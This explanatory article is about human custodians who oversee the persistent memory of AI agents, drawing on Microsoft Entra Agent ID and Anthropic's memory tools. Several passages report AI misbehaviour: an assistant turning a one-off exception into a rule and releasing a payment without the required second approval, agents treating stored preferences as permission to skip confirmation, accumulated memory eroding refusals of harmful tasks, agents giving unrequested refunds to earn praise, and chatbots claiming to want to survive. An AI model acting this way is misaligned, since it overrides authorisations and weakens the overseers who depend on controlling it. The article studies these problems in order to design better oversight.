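# Human custodians for the memory and context of long-running AI assistants

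## What a long-running assistant remembers and what a custodian would oversee

AI assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to begin each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Many now keep facts about the user, standing instructions, permissions, passwords to other services and unfinished tasks from one session to the next. Together, these make up the assistant's persistent context. This context affects what the assistant does weeks or months later, when the people who supplied it may have changed their minds, forgotten about it or left the organisation.

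Companies, researchers and lawmakers have proposed making a person answerable for some part of this material. The role has no standard title or duties; the person is a "sponsor" in one scheme and an "overseer" in another. Here, *custodian* is the general term for a named person who answers for an assistant's persistent context and can inspect, correct and remove what is in it.

The problem can arise even if the assistant doesn't run continuously. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, covers agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email or a payment service. It counts an agent as always-on if the agent keeps a recognisable identity across sessions, holds lasting records that it can alter, and uses those records in later actions. This definition includes an assistant that runs once a day and consults its notes, but not a program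 that runs around the clock and erases everything between requests.

### Weights, context window and memory store

An assistant can draw on information in the model's weights, its context window or a memory store, and a custodian has very different powers over each.

The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. They hold the model's general knowledge and habits, and in ordinary use they stay fixed while many people talk to the same model. Nobody can simply delete a single fact from them. As Ding and colleagues point out, a database row can be deleted without affecting the rest, whereas edits to the weights tend to disturb other things the model has learned. The weights also contain no record of where a given habit came from. Some experimental systems store new experience in small add-on sets of weights, which would leave a custodian almost nothing to read.

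The context window is the text the model can read while it produces a reply, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and results from tools. It empties when the session ends. Even during the session, models tend to neglect material in the middle of a long input.

A memory store holds saved entries, usually plain text, outside the model. Software around the model copies some of these entries into the context window, where they influence the reply much as if someone had just typed them. The model's weights do not have to change. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a personal agent whose store is a handful of files. Separate files hold long-term memories, the agent's core instructions, its defaults for using tools, and a profile of the user. A person can open and read these files, but the agent also rewrites them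 as it runs, and most of a custodian's work would start with those changes.

### One entry, from writing to deletion

Suppose a company uses an assistant to prepare and release payments to its suppliers, and company rules require two people to approve each invoice. In month two, one of the approvers is ill and a supplier is threatening to stop deliveries, so the finance manager tells the assistant to pay this one invoice on her approval alone. At the end of the session, the assistant saves the memory "invoices from this supplier need no second approval". In month five, a larger invoice arrives from the same supplier, and the assistant pays it without asking for a second approval.

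The fault arose when the assistant wrote to memory, because it turned the manager's remark about one invoice into a rule about all invoices. Xu and colleagues looked for this kind of fault in conversations with no attacker. They ran 24-turn conversations of everyday help, in English and Chinese, through OpenClaw, using four language models. They scored the changes in the stored files for weaker confirmation rules, wider use of tools and unchecked autonomy. For comparison, they made copies of the conversations with one malicious instruction planted in each. With all four models, the routine conversations scored within the range of the planted ones. For GPT-5.4, the routine conversations scored 5.47, and the planted ones ranged from 5.03 to 5.96.

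GPT-5.4 also wrote the test conversations, but the fault appeared again in a further run that started from real users' conversations. The score measures what went into the files, not any later harm. So the experiment is good evidence that such notes form easily, but it provides little evidence of how often one leads to a bad payment.

Deciding what to keep is hard even as a task on its own. In *ConMem*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,079 synthetic cases around memories that were too general, credited to the wrong person or too private to keep. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tried and decided correctly 75 per cent of the time. Its balanced accuracy, which prevents a high score from simply favouring the most common answer, was 64 per cent.

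A company could check each new memory entry before the assistant uses it. Ding and colleagues make this a separate stage, in which a new entry stays in quarantine until someone or something confirms that its source is trustworthy and that the permission behind it still holds. This kind of check is a write approval, and there was none in the payments case.

Over the following weeks the memory system may also merge the entry with other old ones and summarise them to save space, a process known as consolidation. By month four the note about one supplier might have become a line in a summary about "trusted suppliers", without the date or the original conversation. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can make a memory less and less accurate.

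The next step is retrieval. When the new invoice arrives, the software searches the store for entries related to it, and the supplier's name is enough to find the note. The search ranks entries by similarity without checking whether they are still true, so an old summary can rank above newer evidence.

Once the entry is in the context window, it can change what the assistant does. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models stored descriptions of a user's temperament, such as thrift or impatience, and then set them professional tasks where temperament was irrelevant. The memories still changed the settings that the models passed to their tools, making them worse at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. All eight models were affected, though the rates are probably well above what ordinary use would produce,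 because the researchers repeatedly refined their 105 scenarios as a stress test.

If someone in the company now finds the note and corrects it, the correction fixes only that entry. Summaries made from the old wording, and any routine the assistant has built on it, stay the same unless the system updates them too. Deletion has the same weakness, because the entry disappears from the on-screen list while a copy remains in a summary or a search index.

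The company might also roll the store back to an earlier version, but the money will still be gone. Ding and colleagues distinguish between reversing a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world, which is the hardest. Restoring an earlier state can even add to the damage. An agent that resumes from an old checkpoint may resend a payment request in slightly different words, and the receiving system may treat it as a new one. To find out which payments relied on the note, the company needs an audit trail that shows which entries the assistant used for each payment. Nobody can reliably reconstruct this afterwards if the assistant didn't record it at the time.

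### Permissions, commitments and the six properties

A wrong fact about where a user lives mostly leads to a wrong answer. Ding and colleagues are more worried about the other things that persist: access tokens, consents, open tasks, promises to third parties, and triggers that start the assistant working when a condition is met. An access token can still open an account long after the user meant it to lapse. An assistant can resume a task that somebody cancelled last week. A reminder or a scheduled transfer can go off based on a permission that no longer exists.

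An assistant can also come to treat a memory as a permission. In an example that Ding and colleagues develop from the work of Xu and colleagues, a user's liking for fast checkout builds up over many conversations until the assistant treats it as permission, which no one gave, to skip the confirmation step on a purchase. The assistant came to treat the supplier note as a permission too, and the note could do harm only because the assistant also had standing access to the company's bank account. A custodian who could see the remembered facts but not the assistant's credentials and open tasks would miss half of what made the payment possible.

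Ding and colleagues propose six properties by which to examine any stored item. The table applies them to the note.

| Property | What it asks | The supplier note |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who or what permits this item to influence an action? | The manager allowed one payment. Nobody allowed a rule. |
| Scope | Which people, tasks, tools and dates does it cover? | The exception covered one invoice. The note covers every invoice from the supplier, with no end date. |
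| Mutability | Can someone revise it, replace it or let it lapse? | An expiry date in month two would have prevented the payment in month five. |
| Provenance | Where did it come from, and how has it changed since? | A link to the manager's message would show that the note overstates it. |
| Recoverability | Can anyone trace and reverse what followed from it? | The company needs a list of the payments that relied on the note, and a way to reclaim the money. |
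| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment the assistant can carry out? | "The manager waived the second approval once" is evidence. The saved wording works as a policy. |

The properties depend on one another. Without provenance, it is hard to establish authority because nobody can tell who said what. The other properties also matter more when an item leads more directly to action. A supplier's postal address needs very little documentation, but an entry that releases money should have an author, a limit and an expiry date.

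### Whether memory can change an assistant's aims

A more ambitious reason to watch the store is that memory might change what an assistant is in effect trying to do. *Alignment* is the fit between an AI system's aims and what its developers and users want, and developers do much of the work on it in training, before release. The essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that this work might not last. An assistant that learns on the job is far more valuable than one that cannot, so developers will build memory in. Most of what it learns will be harmless, such as which folder a report belongs in. But beliefs about the world govern how anyone pursues a goal, and occasionally a new belief changes what the goal means in practice.

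The essay gives the example of a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. It also describes an assistant that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest to people, then concludes that some animals or AI systems are people too and stores that conclusion. The assistant's conduct changes even though its aim is worded the same. Blocking such beliefs is difficult because the assistant acquires them in the same way as useful ones.

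In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a standard set of programming problems for three rounds and distil strategies from its own attempts. Before this, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests in a test of harmful coding tasks. With the strategies in its context window, it refused 54.4 per cent, although its weights had not changed. They also gave seven models hand-written histories of past dealings in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of the cases, leading models repeated what had earned good responses before, at the expense of the user or the business. For example, customers give good feedback when an agent offers refunds they didn't request, so the agent offers more.

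*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated views before and after a stretch of activity. GPT-5's stated views shifted in 54.7 per cent of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions. When models researched political topics on their own, their stated views shifted in 1.7 to 10.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model. All of these measurements come from text that accumulated in the context window during the experiment, and months of deployment with a memory store could produce larger or smaller shifts.

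So accumulated text can change an assistant's conduct, including conduct that matters for safety, while the weights stay the same. It is conjecture that such changes add up to lasting new aims over a long deployment. The fall in refusals might only mean that pages of coding advice crowd out caution, which is a problem but not a new goal. The essay's author calls the conclusions provisional and the signs in existing systems early and noisy. Those signs include anecdotes about chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. The payments case illustrates the argument on a small scale without relying on the conjecture. The assistant still aims to pay valid invoices, but a stored belief has changed which invoices it treats as valid.

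### The custodian's role and the four questions

The custodian's role consists of answerability, access and authority. Answerability means that when the month-five payment comes to light, a person named in advance has to explain how the note got there and why it stayed. Access means that this person can read the entries, see where they came from and find out which actions drew on them. Authority means that they can correct an entry, remove it or withdraw the permission behind it without having to ask an engineer. A manager who is named on a form but cannot open the store can do little about a bad entry, while an engineer who can edit every entry without having to explain the changes to anyone creates a different risk.

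*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) sets out four principles that would make a custodian's job possible, though it names no custodian. Users should be able to interpret an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them. OpenClaw, as Xu and colleagues describe it, does not meet the last principle because the agent keeps its memory by rewriting its own files.

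Approving single actions is a different job from the custodian's. An employee who approves a payment sees an invoice and a sum, but probably never sees the note. In the payments case, the note eliminated the approval request, so the second approver had nothing to review. Even when approval is requested, it has limits. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* warns that people who have no insight into an agent's decision can only watch the mistake happen.

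The custodian does not have to own the data either. The store may hold a supplier's bank details, an employee's sick leave and a customer's complaints. The people concerned may have a claim to see or erase what relates to them, but none of them has a duty to monitor what the assistant does with the whole store. The owner and the custodian may well be the same person when someone runs a personal assistant at home, but they seldom will be in a company.

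Schemes can be compared by asking who is named, what they can see, what they can change, and who checks them, since it is hard to tell from titles how far a scheme meets this description. New America asks similar questions from the user's side, including whether users can limit or edit what an agent remembers, which services can access that memory, and who is responsible for securing memory that several tools share.

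The custodian has to be a person, or a small group whose members others can find, rather than a whole department such as finance. Custodians should be able to see the assistant's permissions, credentials and open tasks as well as the facts it remembers, and where each of these came from. Their corrections should reach copies and summaries, and they should be able to suspend the assistant until that happens.

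Custodians need to be checked too, because someone who can rewrite an assistant's memory can steer the assistant and hide the evidence. Accountants deal with this risk through separation of duties, under which nobody can make, approve and review the same change alone. In the payments company, the finance manager would be the obvious custodian, but she also made the exception. If she can delete both the note and the record of its deletion, nobody else will find out why the money left the account.

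## Microsoft's requirement of a named human sponsor for every agent

The payments company could already buy a product that requires a responsible person for its assistant. Microsoft Entra is a family of products that organisations use to control who can sign in to which systems. One of them, Entra Agent ID, is generally available and gives an AI agent its own account. Each account must have at least one sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent's purpose, access and continued existence.

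Microsoft explains that agents used to work through tools that each had their own accounts, which made it hard to tell which agent had done what. When it met customers in finance, retail, telecommunications and the public sector, it found that agents were appearing in their admin portals without clear accountability. The company stated its remedy in its 2026 Digital Defense Report: "No environment should ever have an agent without a human to answer for it." Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, a commentary on that report, argues that the harder question is what an organisation must give this person for the role to be more than a name on an inventory.

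### Sponsor, owner and manager

Agent ID has three roles. The sponsor is usually a business owner, product manager or team lead who knows what the agent is for. The owner is usually a developer or IT administrator who sets the agent up and looks after its credentials, such as the keys it signs in with. The manager is the person the agent reports to in the organisation's hierarchy. The table shows the powers Microsoft gives each role.

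| | Sponsor | Owner | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the role compulsory? | Yes, for most records | No | No |
| Who can hold it? | People and some kinds of group | People and software accounts, but not groups | One person |
| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Re-enable it | No | Yes | No |
| Delete it in a way that others can reverse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restore it, or delete it for good | No | Yes | No |
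| Change credentials and settings | No | Yes | No |
| Change who the sponsors are | Yes | Yes | No |
| Request access for it | Yes | Yes | Only for the agent's user account |

Microsoft's documentation used to list both enabling and disabling agents among a sponsor's powers, but *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a comparison of the old and new wording, shows that Microsoft dropped "enabling" in September 2026. A sponsor who disables or deletes an agent by mistake now has to ask an owner or an administrator to recover it. This suits an overseer, who may need to stop an agent quickly but can wait for a second person before starting it again.

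A blueprint is a template for creating agents, and an agent identity is the account of one agent made from it. Microsoft requires both to have a sponsor from creation. A blueprint principal, which represents the blueprint inside an organisation, does not need a sponsor at creation. An agent may also have a user account, for services designed around human users, and that account never needs a sponsor. Anyone who sponsors a user account can request access for it but cannot change the account. Microsoft therefore recommends treating the agent identity's sponsor as primarily responsible, and naming the same person or group on both records if the user account has a sponsor.

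Even then, an agent may not have its own identity. Microsoft says that unpublished agents in the same project on Foundry, one of its platforms for building agents, share an identity, and that each gets its own only when it is published. Other agents have had no Agent ID. In September 2026, Microsoft started automatically moving such agents in Copilot Studio, another of its building tools, to Agent IDs. That date comes from *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party log of changes to Microsoft's documentation that consists mostly of short AI-written summaries.

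### An agent's life from creation to deletion

Suppose a developer in the finance department builds the payments assistant. She creates a blueprint, which makes her the blueprint's owner, and then creates an agent identity from it. Unless she names a sponsor, Entra makes her the sponsor because the request came from her account. Microsoft exempts people with Agent ID administrator roles from this rule so that they don't become responsible for agents they only helped set up. Software that creates an agent with no user behind the request must name a person or an eligible group as the sponsor.

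The new agent can do very little at first. To release payments it needs more permissions, which an organisation can grant in a bundle called an access package. The agent, its sponsor or its owner can request the package, or an administrator can assign it directly. Requests go to approvers the organisation has chosen.

A package can have an end date. As the date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who may request an extension if the policy permits one, and the extension can require new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access, so inattention reduces the agent's power. This is the strongest part of the scheme, but it works only if someone has set an end date.

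Reviewing the agent as a whole is less developed. In May, a customer asked on an event page by Perina (2026) whether Microsoft had a policy for periodically checking that an agent was still in use. A Microsoft employee replied that organisations could require sponsors or owners to do these reviews, but had to manage them manually for the time being. Microsoft has since published previews, or trial versions, of two kinds of policy. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes the first as lifecycle policies, which let an organisation require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors. The organisation can also set grace periods and choose what happens to an agent that fails the check.

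The second preview notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables its identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. Since an agent need not have an owner, administrators can name someone else to receive the notice. The payments assistant would never trigger this policy because it works every week. Gerke, in *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle*, also reports that Microsoft offers automated lifecycle management for agent identities only as a public preview, so a company that wants dependable reconfirmation today still has to schedule it manually.

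When a sponsor leaves the organisation, Entra transfers the role to the sponsor's manager. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026) lists this transfer among the features generally available by the start of June. Organisations can also set up workflows that email the manager and any co-sponsors about the change, but these require an additional licence. Microsoft's instructions still labelled the emails as a preview at the end of April, but the May version did not.

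Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without the emails, the transfer happens silently. The agent keeps its permissions, and the manager doesn't know they are now responsible for it. If the finance manager at the payments company were the sponsor and left in month four, the finance director would be answerable for the month-five payment without having heard of the assistant or the note about the supplier. Microsoft describes the automatic transfer only for sponsors who leave the organisation. If a sponsor moves to another department, the company would have to set up the transfer as a workflow task, or the old sponsor may stay on record for an agent they no longer deal with.

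When the company no longer needs the assistant, the sponsor can disable it or delete its identity. A disabled assistant cannot sign in or obtain new access tokens. The sponsor's deletion is reversible, but only an owner or administrator can restore the identity or erase it permanently. Administrators can also disable a blueprint, which blocks every agent made from it, or block all agents across the organisation. Microsoft cautions against blocking all agents lightly, because teams whose agents stop working may switch to other kinds of account that are harder to monitor.

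### Responsibility without access to memory

Sponsors can see an agent's access, activity and lifecycle stage in a self-service portal called My Account. Anyone with an Entra user account can also open the admin centre, which lists each agent's status, owners, sponsors, permissions and sign-ins. Separate audit logs record administrative changes, such as the creation of an identity.

The documentation gives sponsors, owners and managers no right to read, correct or delete an agent's stored memories. An owner can change the agent's credentials and configuration in Entra, but these are part of its account, not its memory. Some sponsors will be able to open the memory store, but only because they also administer the platform where the agent runs. Microsoft does expect agents to have memory. Its blog post about Entra describes an agent as something that knows about a business or a process, "ideally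 with memory so it can learn and improve".

The sponsor has the opposite problem to a custodian who can read an assistant's memories but not its credentials. The payments assistant's sponsor could see that the assistant had access to the bank account and signed in on the day of the month-five payment, but could not see the note about the supplier. An access review in month three would not have helped much, because the assistant still needed the bank account for its ordinary work and the sponsor would have had good reason to renew its access.

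This gap is most awkward after something has gone wrong. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* makes sponsors responsible for determining, during a security incident, whether an agent's behaviour is expected. For an agent that acts on its memories, this can be hard to judge without reading them. Microsoft's automated monitoring probably would not flag the payment either, because it looks for anomalies such as unfamiliar resources, failed attempts to gain access and sudden spikes in sign-ins, and this payment went through the usual account in the usual way. The sponsor could disable the assistant, but this would stop payments to every supplier. It would also leave the memory store unchanged, so the note would still be there when an owner switched the assistant back on.

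A practical reason for the gap is that Agent ID also covers agents that run on other companies' platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock, and Microsoft may not hold their memories. Whoever runs the agent would have to provide access to its memory, through something like Anthropic's tools for inspecting and restoring it. The power to cut off an agent's access is valuable by itself, but in the terms used here a sponsor is a custodian of the agent's permissions, not its memories.

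### Creators and groups as sponsors

An agent's creator is its default sponsor, so someone is on record from the first day, but the person who checks the agent may be the person who built it. Microsoft acknowledges that creators often sponsor agents that are not yet published, and expects the sponsors of published agents to come from the teams that use them. Having the creator as sponsor is reasonable for an experiment on a developer's own machine, where nobody else knows what the agent does. It becomes a problem if the agent goes into service and nobody replaces the default sponsor.

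Microsoft limits the risk of abuse through least privilege, the principle that people should have only the powers their job requires. A sponsor cannot change the agent's credentials or settings, so a careless or dishonest sponsor can do limited damage through Entra, and outside approvers can still refuse a request for more access. This reasoning holds as long as the sponsor and the owner are different people. In the payments example the roles are not fully separate, since the developer owns the blueprint and has become the sponsor of the agent she made from it. Microsoft's description of the roles doesn't prohibit this overlap. Owners can also choose the sponsors, and sponsors can change who the sponsors are, so neither role needs an independent person to appoint its overseer.

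Least privilege also does little about oversights. A developer who thinks her assistant's instructions are clear will tend to think so again when she reviews them, and restricting her powers will not make her a better reviewer. The simplest remedy is for the company to require a sponsor other than the developer before an agent starts real work. In Foundry, publication would be a natural time to do this because the agent receives a new identity then anyway.

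Sponsors can also be groups, so the record of who is responsible for an agent may name only a department. An agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors, of which no more than five can be groups, and every direct member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that only certain kinds of group qualify because Entra must be able to determine quickly and reliably who is responsible for an agent, and these kinds are the fastest to look up. The restriction is not meant to keep groups small.

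With a group as sponsor, someone can still suspend the agent when one member is ill or on holiday, and a larger group makes this more likely. If a rule such as "everyone in accounts payable" determines membership, the group also stays current as staff come and go, although Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* warns that a change can take up to 24 hours to take effect. Shared responsibility is also fairly safe when an access package is about to expire, because the agent loses its access if each member leaves the notice to the others.

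Having many sponsors works less well when somebody has to investigate and explain a problem. If 40 people sponsor the payments assistant, any of them could have questioned the month-five payment, but none had a particular duty to. The preview policy sets a minimum number of sponsors, so it doesn't address this problem. Under the existing rules, a company could avoid most of it by naming one person as a sponsor and adding a small group as backup. The group would have the same rights in Entra as the named person, so the company would need to keep its own record of who has to give the explanation.

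## Anthropic's tools for inspecting and restoring agent memory

Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service runs agents for companies that don't want to build the surrounding software themselves. Developers who use it can read, edit and restore an agent's memory, whereas a Microsoft sponsor can switch an agent off but cannot read what it remembers. However, Anthropic does not require anyone to be responsible for an agent's memory.

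Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes such agents as asleep most of the time. An event, such as an invoice arriving, wakes the agent, which does its work, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep. By default, each session on Managed Agents starts with nothing from earlier ones, so without a memory store, the payments assistant would have no record in month five of what the finance manager told it in month two.

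### Attaching a store to a session

A memory store on Managed Agents, a feature still in beta, is a collection of text files. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a developer can attach up to eight stores when starting a session but cannot add or remove any while it is running. The agent sees each store as a folder and opens the files with its ordinary file tools. The service adds a short description of each folder to the agent's instructions so the agent knows where to look.

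Access is read-write unless the developer chooses read-only. With read-write access, the agent can create and change files, and other sessions that share the store receive the changes. With read-only access, the file system rejects all writes, so the protection doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

Anthropic suggests separate stores for material with different owners or access rules. The payments company could keep its two-approver rule in a read-only store and let the assistant write its working notes in another. This would protect the rule but not stop the assistant from writing in its notes that one supplier is exempt. In month five, the assistant would read both the rule and the note, and the file permissions would not determine which one it follows.

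The company could make every store read-only, but then the assistant couldn't learn from its work, which is the purpose of giving it memory. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the retailer Rakuten credits memory with 97 per cent fewer first-pass errors. That is a customer's own figure in a launch announcement, but it suggests why companies will want their agents to write to memory.

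Anthropic lets developers set a permission policy for each of an agent's tools, which can require a person's approval before the tool runs. Because the agent writes memories with its ordinary file tools, such a policy can let a person approve memories before they are saved. It would have to cover every tool that can change a file, including the one that runs commands, so the person would also be approving work unrelated to memory. Without such a policy, a new note can influence the next session immediately. Developers can also give each session an empty store for drafts and have a person copy the entries worth keeping into a read-only store. The assistant would then stop learning unless someone read the drafts every day.

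### Repairing the supplier note

Suppose the finance director asks an investigator to find out why the assistant released the month-five payment. The investigator needs access to the memory store, either through the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for developers, or through the API, which lets other software make the same requests. They can list the files by folder and open each one, but it's quicker to start from the payment. Each session's log includes the agent's reads and writes, so the month-five log would show which memory files the assistant opened before it paid. The log wouldn't prove that a particular sentence led to the payment, but a note saying that this supplier needs no second approval would be an obvious candidate.

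The investigator then opens the file's history. Every change to a memory creates a new version, and old versions can only be redacted. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version records the kind of change and whether a user, an API key, an account for software, or an agent's session made it. For the supplier note, that would be the month-two session. The record doesn't identify the person who started the session, so the investigator has to find and read the session's transcript, which contains the manager's request about one invoice. If several employees use the assistant through the same company application, the company may need its own logs to establish who was typing.

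Changes made through a shared API key are equally hard to trace to a person. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced keys that each belong to one person or software account, but the older keys still work.

Next, the investigator writes a corrected version, perhaps "The manager waived the second approval for one invoice in month two. All other invoices from this supplier need two approvers." They can submit it with a fingerprint of the text they read. If the assistant has changed the file in the meantime, the fingerprint no longer matches and the correction fails, so neither of them unknowingly overwrites the other's work.

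The investigator can also roll the file back. No single command does this, so they retrieve an earlier version and save its content as the newest one, which leaves the history intact. In this case a correction is better, because the version from before month two lacks any useful notes the assistant has added since.

The company should stop any session that is already running, because it may still have the old sentence in its context window. The investigator also has to search for the same claim in other files and stores.

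Redaction is for text that should not remain even in a file's history, such as a password or personal data. It blanks the old version's content, file path, size and fingerprint but keeps the record of who made the change and when. Nobody can redact the current version of a file, so the correction has to come first. The supplier note contains nothing secret and is the best evidence of what went wrong, so the company should not redact it. Redaction would be appropriate if the assistant had copied the supplier's bank details into the note.

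These steps don't recover the money, because editing a memory file doesn't reverse a payment. They also don't change the assistant's access to the account, since Anthropic treats memory and permissions as separate parts of an always-on agent. But the company can search the session logs for other payments the assistant made after reading the note.

### What an auditor could find on day 45

The investigation above depends on the month-two version still existing three months later. Anthropic keeps each version for 30 days after the change and may then delete it. The exception is that if a memory has not been deleted, Anthropic always keeps its recent versions, whatever their age, but it does not specify how many count as recent. It advises customers who want a longer history to export the versions through the API.

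The table shows what the store would contain in different circumstances if an auditor arrived 45 days after the assistant wrote the supplier note and nobody had exported anything.

| What happened after day 0 | What the auditor finds in the store | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file | The note and the session that wrote it | Nothing |
| The assistant rewrote the file many times | The current text and some recent versions | The original version, and so the link to the session that introduced the note |
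| Someone corrected the note and redacted the original on day 20 | The correction and who made it | The original wording |
| Someone deleted the file on day 20 | A record of who deleted it and when | The wording, because the deletion record contains no text |
| Someone deleted the file on day 10 | Possibly nothing | The note and the record of its deletion |
| Someone deleted the whole store | Nothing | The entire history |

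Session transcripts can fill some of these gaps. Anthropic keeps them until the customer deletes them, so the auditor may find the manager's remark and the assistant's original note even after the version is gone. But without the version, the auditor has no record of which session to check and may have to search weeks of payments work. The company may also have deleted old transcripts for privacy, since they contain whatever else employees typed.

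Versions record changes to a file but not who read it. The auditor cannot tell from them whether a colleague read the note on day 15 and left it unchanged, which is one of the main things investigators would want to know when deciding who was responsible.

A weekly export would solve most of the retention problem, and a company with a legal duty to keep records for longer would need one anyway. The exports should go somewhere the store's administrators cannot alter them. Otherwise, the finance manager in the payments case could remove the note and its history by deleting the store, if she had the necessary access. Since July 2026, Managed Agents has also been able to send automatic notices about a store's lifecycle events. The company could send these to a second person, but they wouldn't restore anything that had been deleted.

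### Dreams and the comparison of two stores

Over many sessions, a memory store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Anthropic consolidates stores through a process it calls dreaming, in which a Claude model builds a new store from an existing one and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the model merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds in the transcripts. A dream usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours, and it never changes the original store.

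The developer can then attach the new store to future sessions or discard it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that dreaming can update memory automatically or wait for someone to review the changes. Because dreaming doesn't change the original store, an automatic update presumably means that the developer's software switches to the new store without a person reading it first.

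SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported the launch on 6 May, although Anthropic's announcement is now dated 19 May. Dreaming is still a research preview, a trial stage before general release. Anthropic's documentation uses that label on a page that also lists Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

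Some evidence suggests that a dream can repair a false memory. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes experiments in which Claude played Pokémon Red and kept notes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports that Claude had to cross a cave from west to east, but its notes wrongly placed a building near the entrance on the eastern side. Whenever Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed, and it fell off the same ledge three times. A dream then compared the notes with the word-for-word log of the session and corrected the error. With the new notes, Claude crossed the cave and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps.

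The supplier note would be a harder test because its accuracy depends on what the manager authorised, whereas the building's location could be checked against the log. A dream that included the month-two transcript might detect that she was talking about one invoice. If the developer selected only later sessions, the dream might find several payments that went through on one approval without complaint, which could look like confirmation of the note. The preference for the latest value could also do harm, because the exception is newer than the two-approver rule it contradicts.

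A reviewer who compares the two stores can catch some of these errors before they affect any work. If "this supplier" has become "trusted suppliers", the reviewer can see the change and correct the new store or throw it away. The transcript of the dream also remains available and shows which sessions and files the model read. If the new store causes trouble later, the company can go back to the old one.

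A reviewer who looks only at the differences between the old and new stores will miss the false exemption if both contain it. A dream may also move and combine so many files that almost everything looks different. The error is also harder to spot when it is well written. "Urgent invoices from established suppliers can go out on one approval" reads like company policy, even though it came from one remark on a day when an approver was ill.

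The new store's version history probably won't show the source either. Anthropic attributes an agent's changes to the session that made them, and a dream runs in its own session, so the history will probably list the dream as the source of the changes. A reviewer needs the old store to find the original conversation. Anthropic advises developers to archive or delete the old store after switching to the new one. Archiving makes the store permanently read-only, while deletion destroys its history, so archiving is better for any store that may need an audit.

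The amount a custodian has to read depends partly on the model. In another of the Pokémon experiments, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written nearly a million characters in 413 files after about 10,000 steps and had won one of the badges that mark progress in the game. Claude Fable 5 had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and had won four badges. A person could read Fable's notes in roughly half an hour, but Sonnet's would take more than a working day. Thomas cautions in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that this compares one game per model, as described by the company that makes both.

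### ChatGPT's automatic memory updating

OpenAI also has a process called "dreaming", which updates ChatGPT's memory of its users in the background. The technology news site Thurrott covered the start of the current version's rollout in June 2026. Before dreaming, ChatGPT saved separate facts during a chat, often at the user's request, and these went out of date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT メモリ機能のより強固な基盤*, the Japanese edition of the announcement, gives the example of a planned trip to Singapore in July. After the trip, the system rewrites the memory to record that the user went there in July 2026.

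Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary. ChatGPT can also list the sources behind a reply, though the list may be incomplete. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting its source. To remove a saved memory fully, a user has to delete the memory, the chat where it first came up, and any other copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

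The user is the obvious person to watch over ChatGPT's memory, because the user knows whether the trip to Singapore took place. But the user may see only part of what the system uses. A developer on Managed Agents can read every file in full and add a review before each consolidation. The two products serve different customers, so Claude's consumer app is a fairer comparison with ChatGPT. Anthropic says in its *Release notes* that everything the app remembers appears in a list of topics, where users can edit or delete any item.

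### Powers without an assigned person

Managed Agents offers most of the access and authority that a custodian needs over stored memories, but it does not make anyone answerable for them. Anthropic's guides to memory stores, versions and dreams explain what developers can do without requiring a company to name anyone who must read new entries, review a dream or explain a bad one. Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents* noted at the launch that it was still unclear how such systems would meet requirements for transparency, control and data management.

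There are good reasons to leave this choice to the deployer. Anthropic cannot know who in a company may waive a second approval, and the same product has to suit a hobbyist's coding assistant and an insurer's document checks. Anthropic also suggests a separate store for each end user, so a product with 50,000 users might have 50,000 stores. One employee named as custodian of them all could read hardly any, and the users would be better placed to check their own entries. Requiring a named custodian can also become a formality, as when Microsoft makes an agent's creator its sponsor by default.

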